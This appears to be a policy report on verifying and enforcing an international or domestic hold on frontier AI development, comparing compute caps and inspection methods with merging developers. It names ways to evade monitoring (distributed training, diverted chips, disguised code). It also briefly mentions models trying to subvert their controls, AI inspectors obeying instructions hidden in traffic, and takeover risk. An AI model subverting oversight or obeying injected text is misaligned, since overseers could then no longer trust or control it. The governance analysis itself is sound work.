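*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how much compute would have to be cut to offset AIs becoming better at research. In the model, the pace of progress equals the research productivity of the current AI multiplied by the square root of the compute spent on research. The paper assumes that productivity rises tenfold between an "Automated Coder" and a much more capable AI, so research compute would have to fall to a hundredth of its earlier level to keep the pace the same. A cut to a thirteenth, as in one of the AI Futures Project's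 options, would slow progress by a factor of only 3.6. These numbers come from the paper's assumptions rather than from measurements, but it seems right that better models can achieve more with a small amount of leftover compute.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI is already speeding up progress. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. This suggests engineers have become more productive, but their work does not necessarily make models more capable. Anthropic's tests of capability show a speed-up, while Epoch AI's showed none as of August.

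IFP reports that in a long-running experiment at Anthropic, models now clearly outperform people given the same amount of time to speed up the training of an AI model. It also cites a simple METR forecast that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP thinks that even full automation might only keep the current trend going, and that progress could slow if training data ran short or if gains on easily checked work, such as mathematics, did not carry over to messier tasks. But a government could not safely assume that automation will speed up progress only slightly throughout a hold of several years.

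In the worst case, automated research would speed itself up without any new chips. This could happen if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubled training efficiency, because each advance would then help produce the next one faster. Epoch AI reports estimates both above and below that threshold. It thinks the need for large training runs makes runaway acceleration less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research could improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A training run capped at 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one that uses 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the acceleration but probably not stop it.

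### Training across many small sites

Developers usually train large models in one place because the chips have to exchange a lot of information. In distributed training, separate sites train the same model over ordinary networks. A developer could use this to evade a limit on the size of unmonitored clusters. If the network did not slow training, 19 clusters of 16 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1,800 clusters, which would be much harder to buy and operate secretly.

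Real networks slow distributed training down. Barnett gives no figure for the largest distributed run so far, but notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing more efficient techniques. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted number of chips, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a capable state might be able to disguise that traffic.

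Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips in declared data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger updates that sites exchange during training. Scher and Thiergart think this would need physical access for inspectors and only minor changes to existing technology. It would not restrict chips that inspectors had not found, or prevent a model from doing research inside one group.

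### Keeping a cap effective

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, the cap would have to fall at the same rate. Regulators could enforce this for a while in data centers they already monitored. But a single H100 can perform 10²² FLOP in less than ten months, so before long they would have to monitor individual chips. A very low cap would also rule out many alignment experiments that involve training.

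Regulators could use capability tests to decide when to lower the cap. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but they also got false alarms in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. A regulator would therefore need other evidence before acting. A more serious weakness is that tests of a new model come after its training, and Barnett points out that nobody yet knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone. The largest openly available models are only about a terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary hard drive.

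Limits on research address the cause more directly than limits on computing power. Barnett thinks governments would need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. These limits might be practical because few people can currently advance the frontier, and a state would have trouble hiding a secret project that recruited many of them. Regulators could track these researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

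But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments may not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. Since many useful ideas have needed only a few chips, the limits would also have to cover university laboratories. Once AI could do the research, the limits would accomplish much less unless regulators also controlled inference.

Plan A does nearly the opposite and makes companies publish their AI research, which reduces the reward for finding a better training method. But anyone with hidden chips could use what the companies published. Publication therefore suits a hold with very little undeclared compute, while secrecy would be safer if many chips were unaccounted for.

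A single project could limit capability more easily than a regulator overseeing several companies. When companies face the same training cap, better methods become one of the main ways to get ahead, so the cap gives them a reason to do research that undermines it. The managers of a single project would not have that reason, and could tell staff and AI agents to stop working on capability. They could also stop selling access to the best model, which would make distillation harder, but they would lose the revenue. A regulator could order separate companies to do the same things, but would have to enforce the orders at each one.

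Merging the companies would do much less to restrain people outside the project. They could still use published methods, stolen models and hidden chips, and their progress would pressure the project to abandon its own ceiling. Limiting compute could probably hold capability fairly steady for a year or two, if governments set the cap well below the frontier and controlled what existing models worked on. Holding it steady for ten years would depend at least as much on controlling research as on limiting compute, whether there was one developer or several.

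## Checking compliance across many developers

If several companies keep their own chips and staff during a hold, each will want proof that the others are obeying it. An inspector would have to establish that the companies have declared every large group of chips, are using each group as they say they are, and are not hiding forbidden work among permitted work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job a little differently. For declared work, inspectors confirm that models and their outputs came from the computation the company described, and that the models, data and code have the required properties. Inspectors also have to account for the rest of the time on known chips. Finally, they have to look for unknown chips, because even perfect records from declared data centers would not reveal an undeclared one.

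Some chips would already be unaccounted for when inspections began. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Scher and Thiergart propose looking for such chips mainly by tracing them from the factory. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and distributed training lets many small sites train one model together.

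Satellite and infrared images can reveal a large site by its construction and heat. Intelligence agencies can collect them without anyone's permission, and the images expose no code or customer data. But they cannot show what the chips are computing, so Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods.

### Auditors inside the companies

Much of what an inspector needs to know is easiest to learn from inside the company. When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, he called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first team on 15 October. Six people from METR have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

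METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed what these terms mean in practice. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is close to what an inspector would ask during a hold. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A rival reading the report cannot check the reasoning, so it has to trust METR's judgment.

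Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks it would be a mistake to trust METR as a check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. A law could require developers to give auditors access, and could fund more auditors. The social ties would be harder to remove, since the people qualified to audit a frontier developer often know the people who work there.

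OpenAI has gone less far. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, with access limited to an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Both teams would be unlikely to notice an undeclared training run through this work.

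Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot looks much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. Apollo secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, so readers should be able to tell what it could not examine.

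Access during development matters because a company could break a ceiling with a model it never released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about safety. The problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose long before outsiders usually test a model, so testing the final version could not have caught them.

Certifying that a company has stopped capability research would be a different job from assessing its risks. Auditors would need records of chip use and would have to apply the same definitions at every company. There is some precedent for one assessor working with rival companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to their most capable internal models during the same month.

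### Whistleblowers and interviews

Auditors can miss things that employees know. A whistleblower programme gives staff a safe channel for reporting violations, and perhaps a reward. Regular interviews give inspectors a chance to notice inconsistent stories. Either could start soon without new technology. A well-designed whistleblower programme would limit what staff may disclose and keep their reports out of public view, so it need not expose a company's other secrets.

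Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowing and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. More than 1,300 employees signed the July statement on pacing, so an American company planning a secret frontier run would have reason to worry that its own staff would report it. This deterrent may weaken as AI agents take over more of the research and fewer people need to know what the agents are doing.

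### Checking that a cluster only serves customers

Suppose a company declares a cluster of 10,240 H100s and says it only runs finished models for customers. An inspection could combine several methods from Scher and Thiergart with the design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026. The quantities below are illustrative.

Inspectors first count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. This could begin immediately, and it exposes the layout of the site but none of the company's code. However, it doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

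The company then divides the chips into 80 groups of 128, each with the kind of slow outside link that Scher and Thiergart propose. If the link carries 10 megabytes a second, it can transmit more than a million words every second, probably more than the group could generate. But a training update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours to send, and ordinary training exchanges updates many times an hour.

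Inspectors can check these limits without reading any data. The main uncertainty is how far developers could get with training methods that communicate less. There is little public evidence of how those methods perform across thousands of groups. Services that handle video would also need faster links than those that handle text, which would require a looser limit.

Next, inspectors attach a network tap to each group's connection. The tap copies the traffic and turns each batch into a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data but does not reveal the data's contents. Inspectors receive the hashes, while the company keeps the traffic and cannot alter its records later without producing a mismatch. The company can compare everything the tap sends out with its own calculation to check that the tap isn't leaking secrets.

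Inspectors then choose some fingerprints at random. For each one, the company loads the original traffic, the declared model and a record of its settings into a small, sealed set of computers on the same site. These computers repeat the calculation and report only whether the answer matches. If the company had faked one record in a thousand, 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The same number of checks works whether the company serves a million answers or a trillion, so re-running samples can take little compute.

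Repeating a computation has to give exactly the same answers, or small differences could carry hidden messages. AI chips round their results, so doing the same sums in a different order can change the last digits. According to the draft, recording the hardware, the software and how many requests the chips processed together should be enough for an exact repeat. Network taps are already common in stock exchanges and corporate security, but engineers have not yet tested a complete system of this kind against a determined attacker.

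Finally, inspectors check that the declared work fills the time available by estimating how much computation the recorded answers needed and comparing it with what the chips could have done. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second per chip, a gap of 1% would allow 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared computation in a year, above the highest threshold in the MIRI draft agreement. The slow links between groups make such a gap much less useful. Spread evenly, it would come to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP in each group, and the groups could not easily combine their work. A company could devote one whole group to a secret run, but that group would then have no customer traffic to show inspectors.

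Power meters can help with this accounting. They are fairly simple to add and reveal little about the company's business. They are less useful for distinguishing training from inference, because an operator who wants to mislead inspectors can change how the work draws power. Scher and Thiergart expect this distinction to be difficult to make when the adversary is a state.

Even if every check succeeded, inspectors would know only that the cluster had run the declared model, not who had sent the queries. The company's own agents could be using the model to invent better training methods, and the traffic would look like any other inference. Auditors could compare the records with customer accounts and payments, though a friendly outside firm might pose as a customer.

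Otherwise, a person or an AI has to read a sample of the content. The working draft describes using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch. It suggests that an AI inspector could read sampled traffic inside the sealed computers and report only whether it broke the rules. Such inspectors might raise false alarms or follow instructions hidden in the text they read. A hold that lets companies use capable models for alignment research would depend heavily on this unproven method.

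### Evidence from the chips themselves

Inspectors could also get evidence from the chips themselves through attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia already sells a version of this in its Confidential Computing system. In principle, attestation gives inspectors the most detailed evidence with the smallest margin of error, and reveals only the agreed facts. But anyone who extracted the key could forge the statements, and a foreign government would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips might need replacing.

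A related proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a separate secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2026, IFP found that most of the promising verification technologies still had no working prototype.

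The working draft advises against trying to build a complex chip that two rival states would both trust. It notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried to do this for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In the draft's own design, each side supplies its own computers for re-running samples, and a verdict leaves the building only if the two sides' computers agree. Both sides have to trust only simple optical parts, such as glass splitters that copy a beam of light.

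Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about it, could eventually replace those computers. One system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is far too slow to check every answer, but it may be fast enough to check random samples.

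### Where the main surveys differ

Most of the verification methods Scher and Thiergart describe need years of research, but they think governments with enough political will could verify many kinds of agreement quite soon, because physical access can often replace the missing technology. The drawback is that physical access would let inspectors see more than the technology would.

Baker and colleagues propose six independent layers of evidence: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, could detect violations by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The layers don't yet provide this redundancy, because a determined state could probably get around the first three and the effectiveness of the others is unclear.

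Their survey also covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, which includes frontier training runs but not capable agents searching for better algorithms on a small cluster. As they acknowledge, proving that a company obeyed a technical rule does not prove that the rule achieved its purpose.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also outlines workable approaches to verification. Harack expects serious technical and political barriers to verifying some activities, especially compliance with detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons that use AI. A hold that covered only frontier models in data centers could leave those activities aside. Harack also argues that early research can make later agreements easier by reducing the costs and security worries of verification.

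### The design in Plan A

Plan A's audited sites, which *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) calls "whitesites", depend on equipment that works even if the two governments do not trust each other and would take one or two years to develop. To limit a data center to inference, engineers would remove the fast network between its racks of chips and cap the speed of the slower one that remains. Inspectors would add taps, re-run samples and have the racks' memory wiped from time to time, so that a partly trained model could not build up there.

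Even if auditors tracked 98.5% of chips, as the plan estimates, the remainder could be very large. The AI Futures Project gives an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could secretly divert if it started a year before the deal. Its median estimate for a secret project was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That many chips could in theory complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two days. The AI Futures Project argues that this is a reason to let declared compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress, since a secret project can copy new methods but not chips.

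Its authors say that they disagreed among themselves about secret projects and want more research on them. Several engineering questions are also open:

- How much would slow links hinder training methods designed to communicate little?
- Can inspectors wipe memory quickly and completely? In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping a full rack took about 24 hours and appears to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping storage drives outside the racks might shorten this to less than an hour.
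- When inspectors re-run a program, how can they tell whether it is training or inference if the company has disguised the code?
- How much secret information could leak from the computers that re-run the samples?

The last question matters less in Plan A's default version, which requires companies to publish much of their research anyway, but it would matter a great deal to companies that wanted to keep their methods private.

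Readers of the AI Futures Project's launch post also discussed stationing Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. One objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient new method, and each could run it secretly. Inspectors with the expertise to recognise a dangerous discovery would also understand it well enough to pass it on to their own government.

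*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a review of the plan, says the plan is detailed about making compute visible but lacks decision procedures. Inspectors can report that a sample failed to match, but someone still has to decide whether that was cheating.

### A consortium to build the equipment

By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. IFP therefore proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would set targets and fund technical teams. It would also get AI companies to contribute hardware, because a single rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million and few university groups can afford to build a prototype and try to break it.

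The most useful part of the proposal may be a competition among teams that each control a small cluster. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. Many of the methods above seem promising in theory, and the competition would show which ones still work when people try hard to evade them. The consortium would also build a pilot data center to test whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost.

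Governments might need an agreement before the equipment is ready, so IFP also wants American intelligence agencies to learn where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips and how they use them.

### Companies at home and states abroad

Inspecting American companies is much easier than inspecting a foreign state. A court can demand records and punish lies, employees can report violations, and a company has little hope of secretly altering every chip and sensor. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may make domestic enforcement feasible today without new technology. With compulsory auditors and good records of chip use, the US government could probably detect a large forbidden training run at an American company, but it would have more trouble detecting forbidden research on a few chips.

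A state can do much more to deceive inspectors. It can enlist all its companies, intimidate whistleblowers and tamper with equipment at the factory or during installation. The working draft assumes that the inspecting side is equally dangerous and will use its access to steal models. Both sides would therefore have to guard the equipment. They would also have to agree on how to investigate anomalies, because a failed match could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. But a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to escape every random check, since being caught once is enough to expose it.

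IFP expects that, without better technology, a reliable international agreement would require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centers, and warns that pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing". A complete shutdown is fairly easy to verify, because inspectors can see that the chips have no power. A hold that keeps the chips running for customers and alignment research is much harder to verify, and may have to wait until the necessary equipment exists.

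The fourth premise is fairly strong for large training runs within one country, but so far weak between rival states. A merger of American companies would help mainly with domestic compliance, because managers could see small research projects that auditors might miss. China would still want proof that the merged project was obeying the hold, and its inspectors would need the same taps, link limits and sealed computers. A joint project with China would reduce that problem, because staff from both countries would work in the same place, but both governments would still have to look for secret projects outside it.

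## Enforcement strength compared

After an inspector reports a breach, someone still has to stop it. In a merged project, the managers who notice a forbidden experiment can also end it. The fifth premise of the argument for compute governance is that a regulator could stop breaches at separate companies about as reliably as those managers could. This is more plausible for some kinds of breach than for others.

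### A developer that openly refuses

Suppose a company announces that it will train above the ceiling, or stops letting auditors in. Everyone knows about the breach at once, so enforcement depends on how fast the government can act.

A regulator with the right legal powers could have the site's electricity cut within hours. But if the company can first ask a court to block the order, the chips might keep running for weeks. A company with a million H100-equivalents can complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, so the law would have to let the regulator shut the site down before a court hears the appeal.

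A merger would make a defiant team easier to stop, because the head of the merged project could usually take away its access to the chips the same day. The team would also have no investors or lawyers behind it, and no product to sell if it succeeded. Defiance by the head of the project would be much more dangerous, however, because the government would face an opponent with all the country's frontier chips instead of a third or a fifth of them.

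American officials already have some experience restraining separate companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models. It also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and electronic spying agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. But a company that cannot release a model may still be able to use it internally.

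### The NSA's request of 2026

The NSA has also asked developers to pause research into the mathematics behind encryption. This request is closer to what a hold would require. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each discovered mathematical flaws in some of the encryption used on the internet. According to VandeHei, the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress in this area than expected. The discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

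VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report from December 2026, cites two people familiar with the matter who say all three did. One of them says Anthropic has been on hold since October. Google reportedly halted its research in November.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a pause. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that the companies had not slowed their own research.

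If Reuters' sources are right, an informal request stopped the same research at three competing companies without a merger or a new law. That is encouraging, but the request was probably easy to accept because it covered one narrow subject in which the government has an obvious interest. OpenAI's chief, Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was "a little bit of special case" for this reason, and that the government was right to decide who sees what. A request to stop making their models more capable would threaten the companies' main business.

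The pause was also slow and hard to verify. If the reported dates are correct, Anthropic stopped while Google was still working. Outsiders cannot tell exactly what either company gave up. For instance, Anthropic recently published papers on a different kind of cryptography, which may or may not describe work finished before the pause.

The NSA seems to want firmer control. Reuters' sources say it is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and a rule giving it the first look at any significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. With a single project, the government could have ordered all the work to stop on the same day and had only one set of staff and chips to check.

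### Secret use of declared chips

Auditors, re-run samples or a whistleblower might reveal that a company is using declared chips for forbidden work, but they have to do so before the company finishes. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H100s. If a company with a million H100s diverted 5% of them, the run would take 58 days. At 1%, it would take 290. Smaller diversions are harder to notice but leave inspectors more time. Weekly checks on chip use could be fast enough to catch either diversion, while an audit every six months would miss the 5% diversion until the run was over. Neither would help much against a search for better methods that needed only a few chips.

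When a check fails, the manager of a merged project can stop the job and investigate afterwards. A false alarm delays the project by a few days. A regulator who wrongly shuts down a private company's chips costs it revenue and helps its competitors, so the regulator will want stronger evidence before acting, and the company will probably dispute that evidence. A government could act faster by suspending suspicious jobs automatically and compensating companies for mistakes.

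Lifland and colleagues think that if penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might suffice to check how companies divide their compute. They also think simple rules about chips would make corruption easier to expose. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a violation, but it would be easier for an investigator to establish whether chips were serving customers than whether a judgment about risk was corrupt.

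### How much the number of developers matters

More developers make it more likely that at least one will cheat. If each developer had an independent 2% chance of an undetected breach each year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one such breach among *n* developers in *t* years would be 1 − 0.98ⁿᵗ.

| Length of hold | One developer | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 10% |
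| 3 years | 6% | 26% |
| 10 years | 18% | 64% |

To match the single developer, each of the five would have to reduce its own chance to about 0.4% a year.

But the single developer and each of the five companies probably would not have the same 2% chance. That figure is the chance that a developer tries to cheat multiplied by the chance that nobody notices. Suppose these are 10% and 20%, which are also invented numbers. Competitors hire each other's staff, study each other's products and have good reason to report a cheat. Lifland and his co-authors list representatives of other companies among the possible auditors. If scrutiny by competitors halved the chance that nobody notices, the yearly chance of an undetected breach among the five companies would fall from 10% to about 5%.

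A single project may have no independent witness to a breach. If its leaders approved one, their staff might assume the work was legal, and the auditors might answer to the same government as the leaders. If half the attempts went unnoticed for these reasons, the single project's yearly risk would also be 5%. It might make fewer attempts, because it would have no domestic rival to beat. Still, the quality of witnesses could matter as much as the number of developers.

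The companies' chances of a breach are also unlikely to be independent. A sudden Chinese advance could tempt all five at once, and a flaw in one type of monitoring equipment could hide breaches at every site that used it. For a given risk at each company, this correlation makes it less likely that any breach happens, but more likely that several happen together. A breach at one of five equal companies would involve at most a fifth of the chips that a merged project could use.

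Even developers that obey the rules create some risk, and Lifland and his co-authors give an example of how a government might ration it. Their example covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. A good system of risk limits might reduce that chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, they say, the 40% works out to roughly 1% per company per month.

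They do not show the arithmetic, but three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42. They admit that 1% a month is an enormous risk and note that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

If the total stays fixed at 40%, each company's allowance shrinks as more companies join:

| Frontier developers | Monthly allowance for each, over 18 months |
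|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.6% |
| 24 | 0.1% |

These figures also assume that the risks are independent. Slowing down would spread the risk budget over more months, so over 30 months each of three companies could have only about a 0.6% risk a month. A regulator who admitted a new company would have to reduce everyone else's allowance, and the existing companies would surely object. This is awkward for Plan A, which is meant to let dozens of companies reach the frontier. But a merged project that used its whole allowance would be no safer than three companies that used theirs. It would reduce the danger only if it did the same work at less risk, for example by running a hazardous experiment once instead of three times.

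### An outsider with a cheaper method

A small laboratory might find a way to train a powerful model on a few hundred chips. The authorities would probably notice if the laboratory published the method or released a surprisingly good model, but otherwise they might never find out. In their own country, police could seize the chips within a day of getting a warrant, but they could not recall a published method. Abroad, they would need the local government's help to seize the chips.

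Several companies looking for talent and ideas would be more likely than a single project to come across such a laboratory. They would also be potential customers for its method, each with an enormous stock of chips to use it on. These effects work in opposite directions, and both seem small compared with the danger that the method will spread.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a similar episode from Plan A, although the discovery there comes from an established company. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which lets an AI keep learning on the job. All AI research is public, so everyone soon hears about it. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The ban might work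 on companies that both governments can inspect, but it could not stop anyone with hidden chips from using the published results.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, is less worried about hidden projects. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. This seems right while the legal developers are advancing, but during a hold they stay at the ceiling, so even a slow covert project could eventually overtake them.

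### A foreign state that continues

Lifland and his co-authors estimate that the United States leads China by about four to eight months in AI capability. If the United States halted, they think China would take about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. The United States would then have to resume or let China move ahead. A halt by the United States alone might therefore give Amodei one of the one or two extra years he wants for alignment research, but far less than Plan A's ten years.

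Merging the American companies would leave the same gap. The merged project would start the hold with the best model any of them already had, and China would still need about a year to match it. Better protection against theft might extend that somewhat, but separate companies could also improve their security during a hold. Lifland and his co-authors think this could even increase the American lead at the most dangerous capability levels. If the companies raced ahead with their present security, China might get each new model soon after they did.

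American intelligence agencies might notice that China was continuing, but no American court or regulator could stop it. The government would have to rely on negotiation, export controls or force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that deterrence requires states to observe each other's progress reliably, and that this is harder than the proposal suggests. A country could threaten sabotage whether it had one AI project or many, so deterrence gives little reason to merge them. A national merger might provoke sabotage, since foreign governments could easily mistake it for a bid for dominance.

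### A government that wants to resume

The government enforcing the hold might also change its mind. A new president might want better AI weapons, or suspect that China was cheating.

If the state ran the only project, it could resume paused work with an internal order, perhaps in secret. The project's staff would be the most likely to notice, but they might face prosecution for telling anyone. Courts and legislators could intervene only if they found out. With several companies, the government would have to tell each one that the limit had changed. It could quietly exempt a favourite, but the others would probably notice and complain.

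The companies would be complaining about unfair treatment, though, and most would be glad to start again themselves. Their lobbying could make it easier for a government to end a hold openly, even though keeping them separate makes it harder to end one secretly. For someone who worries mainly about a secret restart, that difficulty is a good argument against consolidation.

A hold that only Congress could lift would be more durable under either arrangement. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that Congress controls legislation and spending, courts decide property and constitutional claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Friedman raises these constraints because they would make Plan A hard to start, but they would also make a hold with a firm legal basis hard to abandon.

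Another problem with an international hold is that either government might leave. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken an agreement but cannot give it a reason to stay in as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. Friedman reports that Plan A itself puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, which is equivalent to about 6% a year if the risk is constant.

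### What spare chips do to a later race

If a hold failed, the race that followed could be faster than the one it interrupted. During the hold, companies would use their chips to serve customers or leave them idle, and might keep buying more. Lifland and his co-authors call this unused potential "dry tinder". Kokotajlo says that when the agreement broke down, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. If the stock of chips doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years and a hundredfold in less than seven.

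*Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that progress speeds up with the square root of research compute. If so, ten times the compute would make progress about three times as fast as before the hold, and work that would have taken 18 months could take less than six. With a hundred times the compute, progress would be ten times as fast, and the same work could take less than two months. Better methods that researchers had found but not used would shorten these times further. A hold that collapsed before anyone had learned much about alignment could therefore leave the world worse off than no hold.

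Governments could limit this danger by capping the total number of chips, but Plan A calls for declared compute to grow so that hidden projects have a smaller share of the total. The AI Futures Project instead proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centers the other had built since the deal was made. Friedman says the plan would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, each close to the rival power. Kokotajlo says the aim is to return both countries roughly to where they were before the agreement, so that neither gains from having waited.

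Friedman doubts this would be stable. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive a first strike and hit back, while these data centers would be exposed and very valuable. In a crisis, each government might feel it had to use its chips before it lost them, or might attack first because of a false alarm.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but that no comparable signal would show that an AI project had become dangerous. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. Governments might also destroy data centers for other reasons. For example, China might gain from destroying both countries' AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did.

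The plan's lack of decision procedures makes these risks worse. Smaller penalties, such as switching off one site for a month, might help. But the review predicts that any procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. Kokotajlo replied that a better procedure would be welcome, and that research transparency combined with the threat of destruction would still improve on the present situation.

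Lifland et al. think such a mechanism matters less for a hold in one country, which would probably be short anyway. Merging that country's developers would not reduce the number of spare chips, and the merged developer could return all of them to capability research with a single decision.

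## Intrusiveness compared

The sixth premise is that compute governance is no more intrusive and no less legitimate than consolidation. To compare intrusiveness, we can ask what the authorities would watch, forbid, and take, and how many people each measure would affect. Inspectors in every large data center would affect a few dozen companies, while monitoring software on home computers would affect almost everyone.

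### How burdens spread as thresholds fall

Compute governance applies to few people if it covers only frontier training, and to many more if its thresholds are lower. The table combines thresholds from current law, the MIRI draft agreement and Plan A.

| Threshold | Who comes under it | What they must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run | A few frontier developers | Safety reports today; licences and auditors in a hold |
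| About 760 H100s serving certain foreign companies | Data center operators and those customers | Ownership checks and export licences |
| More than 16 H100s in one place | Many smaller companies and universities | Monitoring, and perhaps moving the chips |
| 10²² FLOP in one training run | Anyone training a medium-sized model | Handing over training code and waiting for approval |
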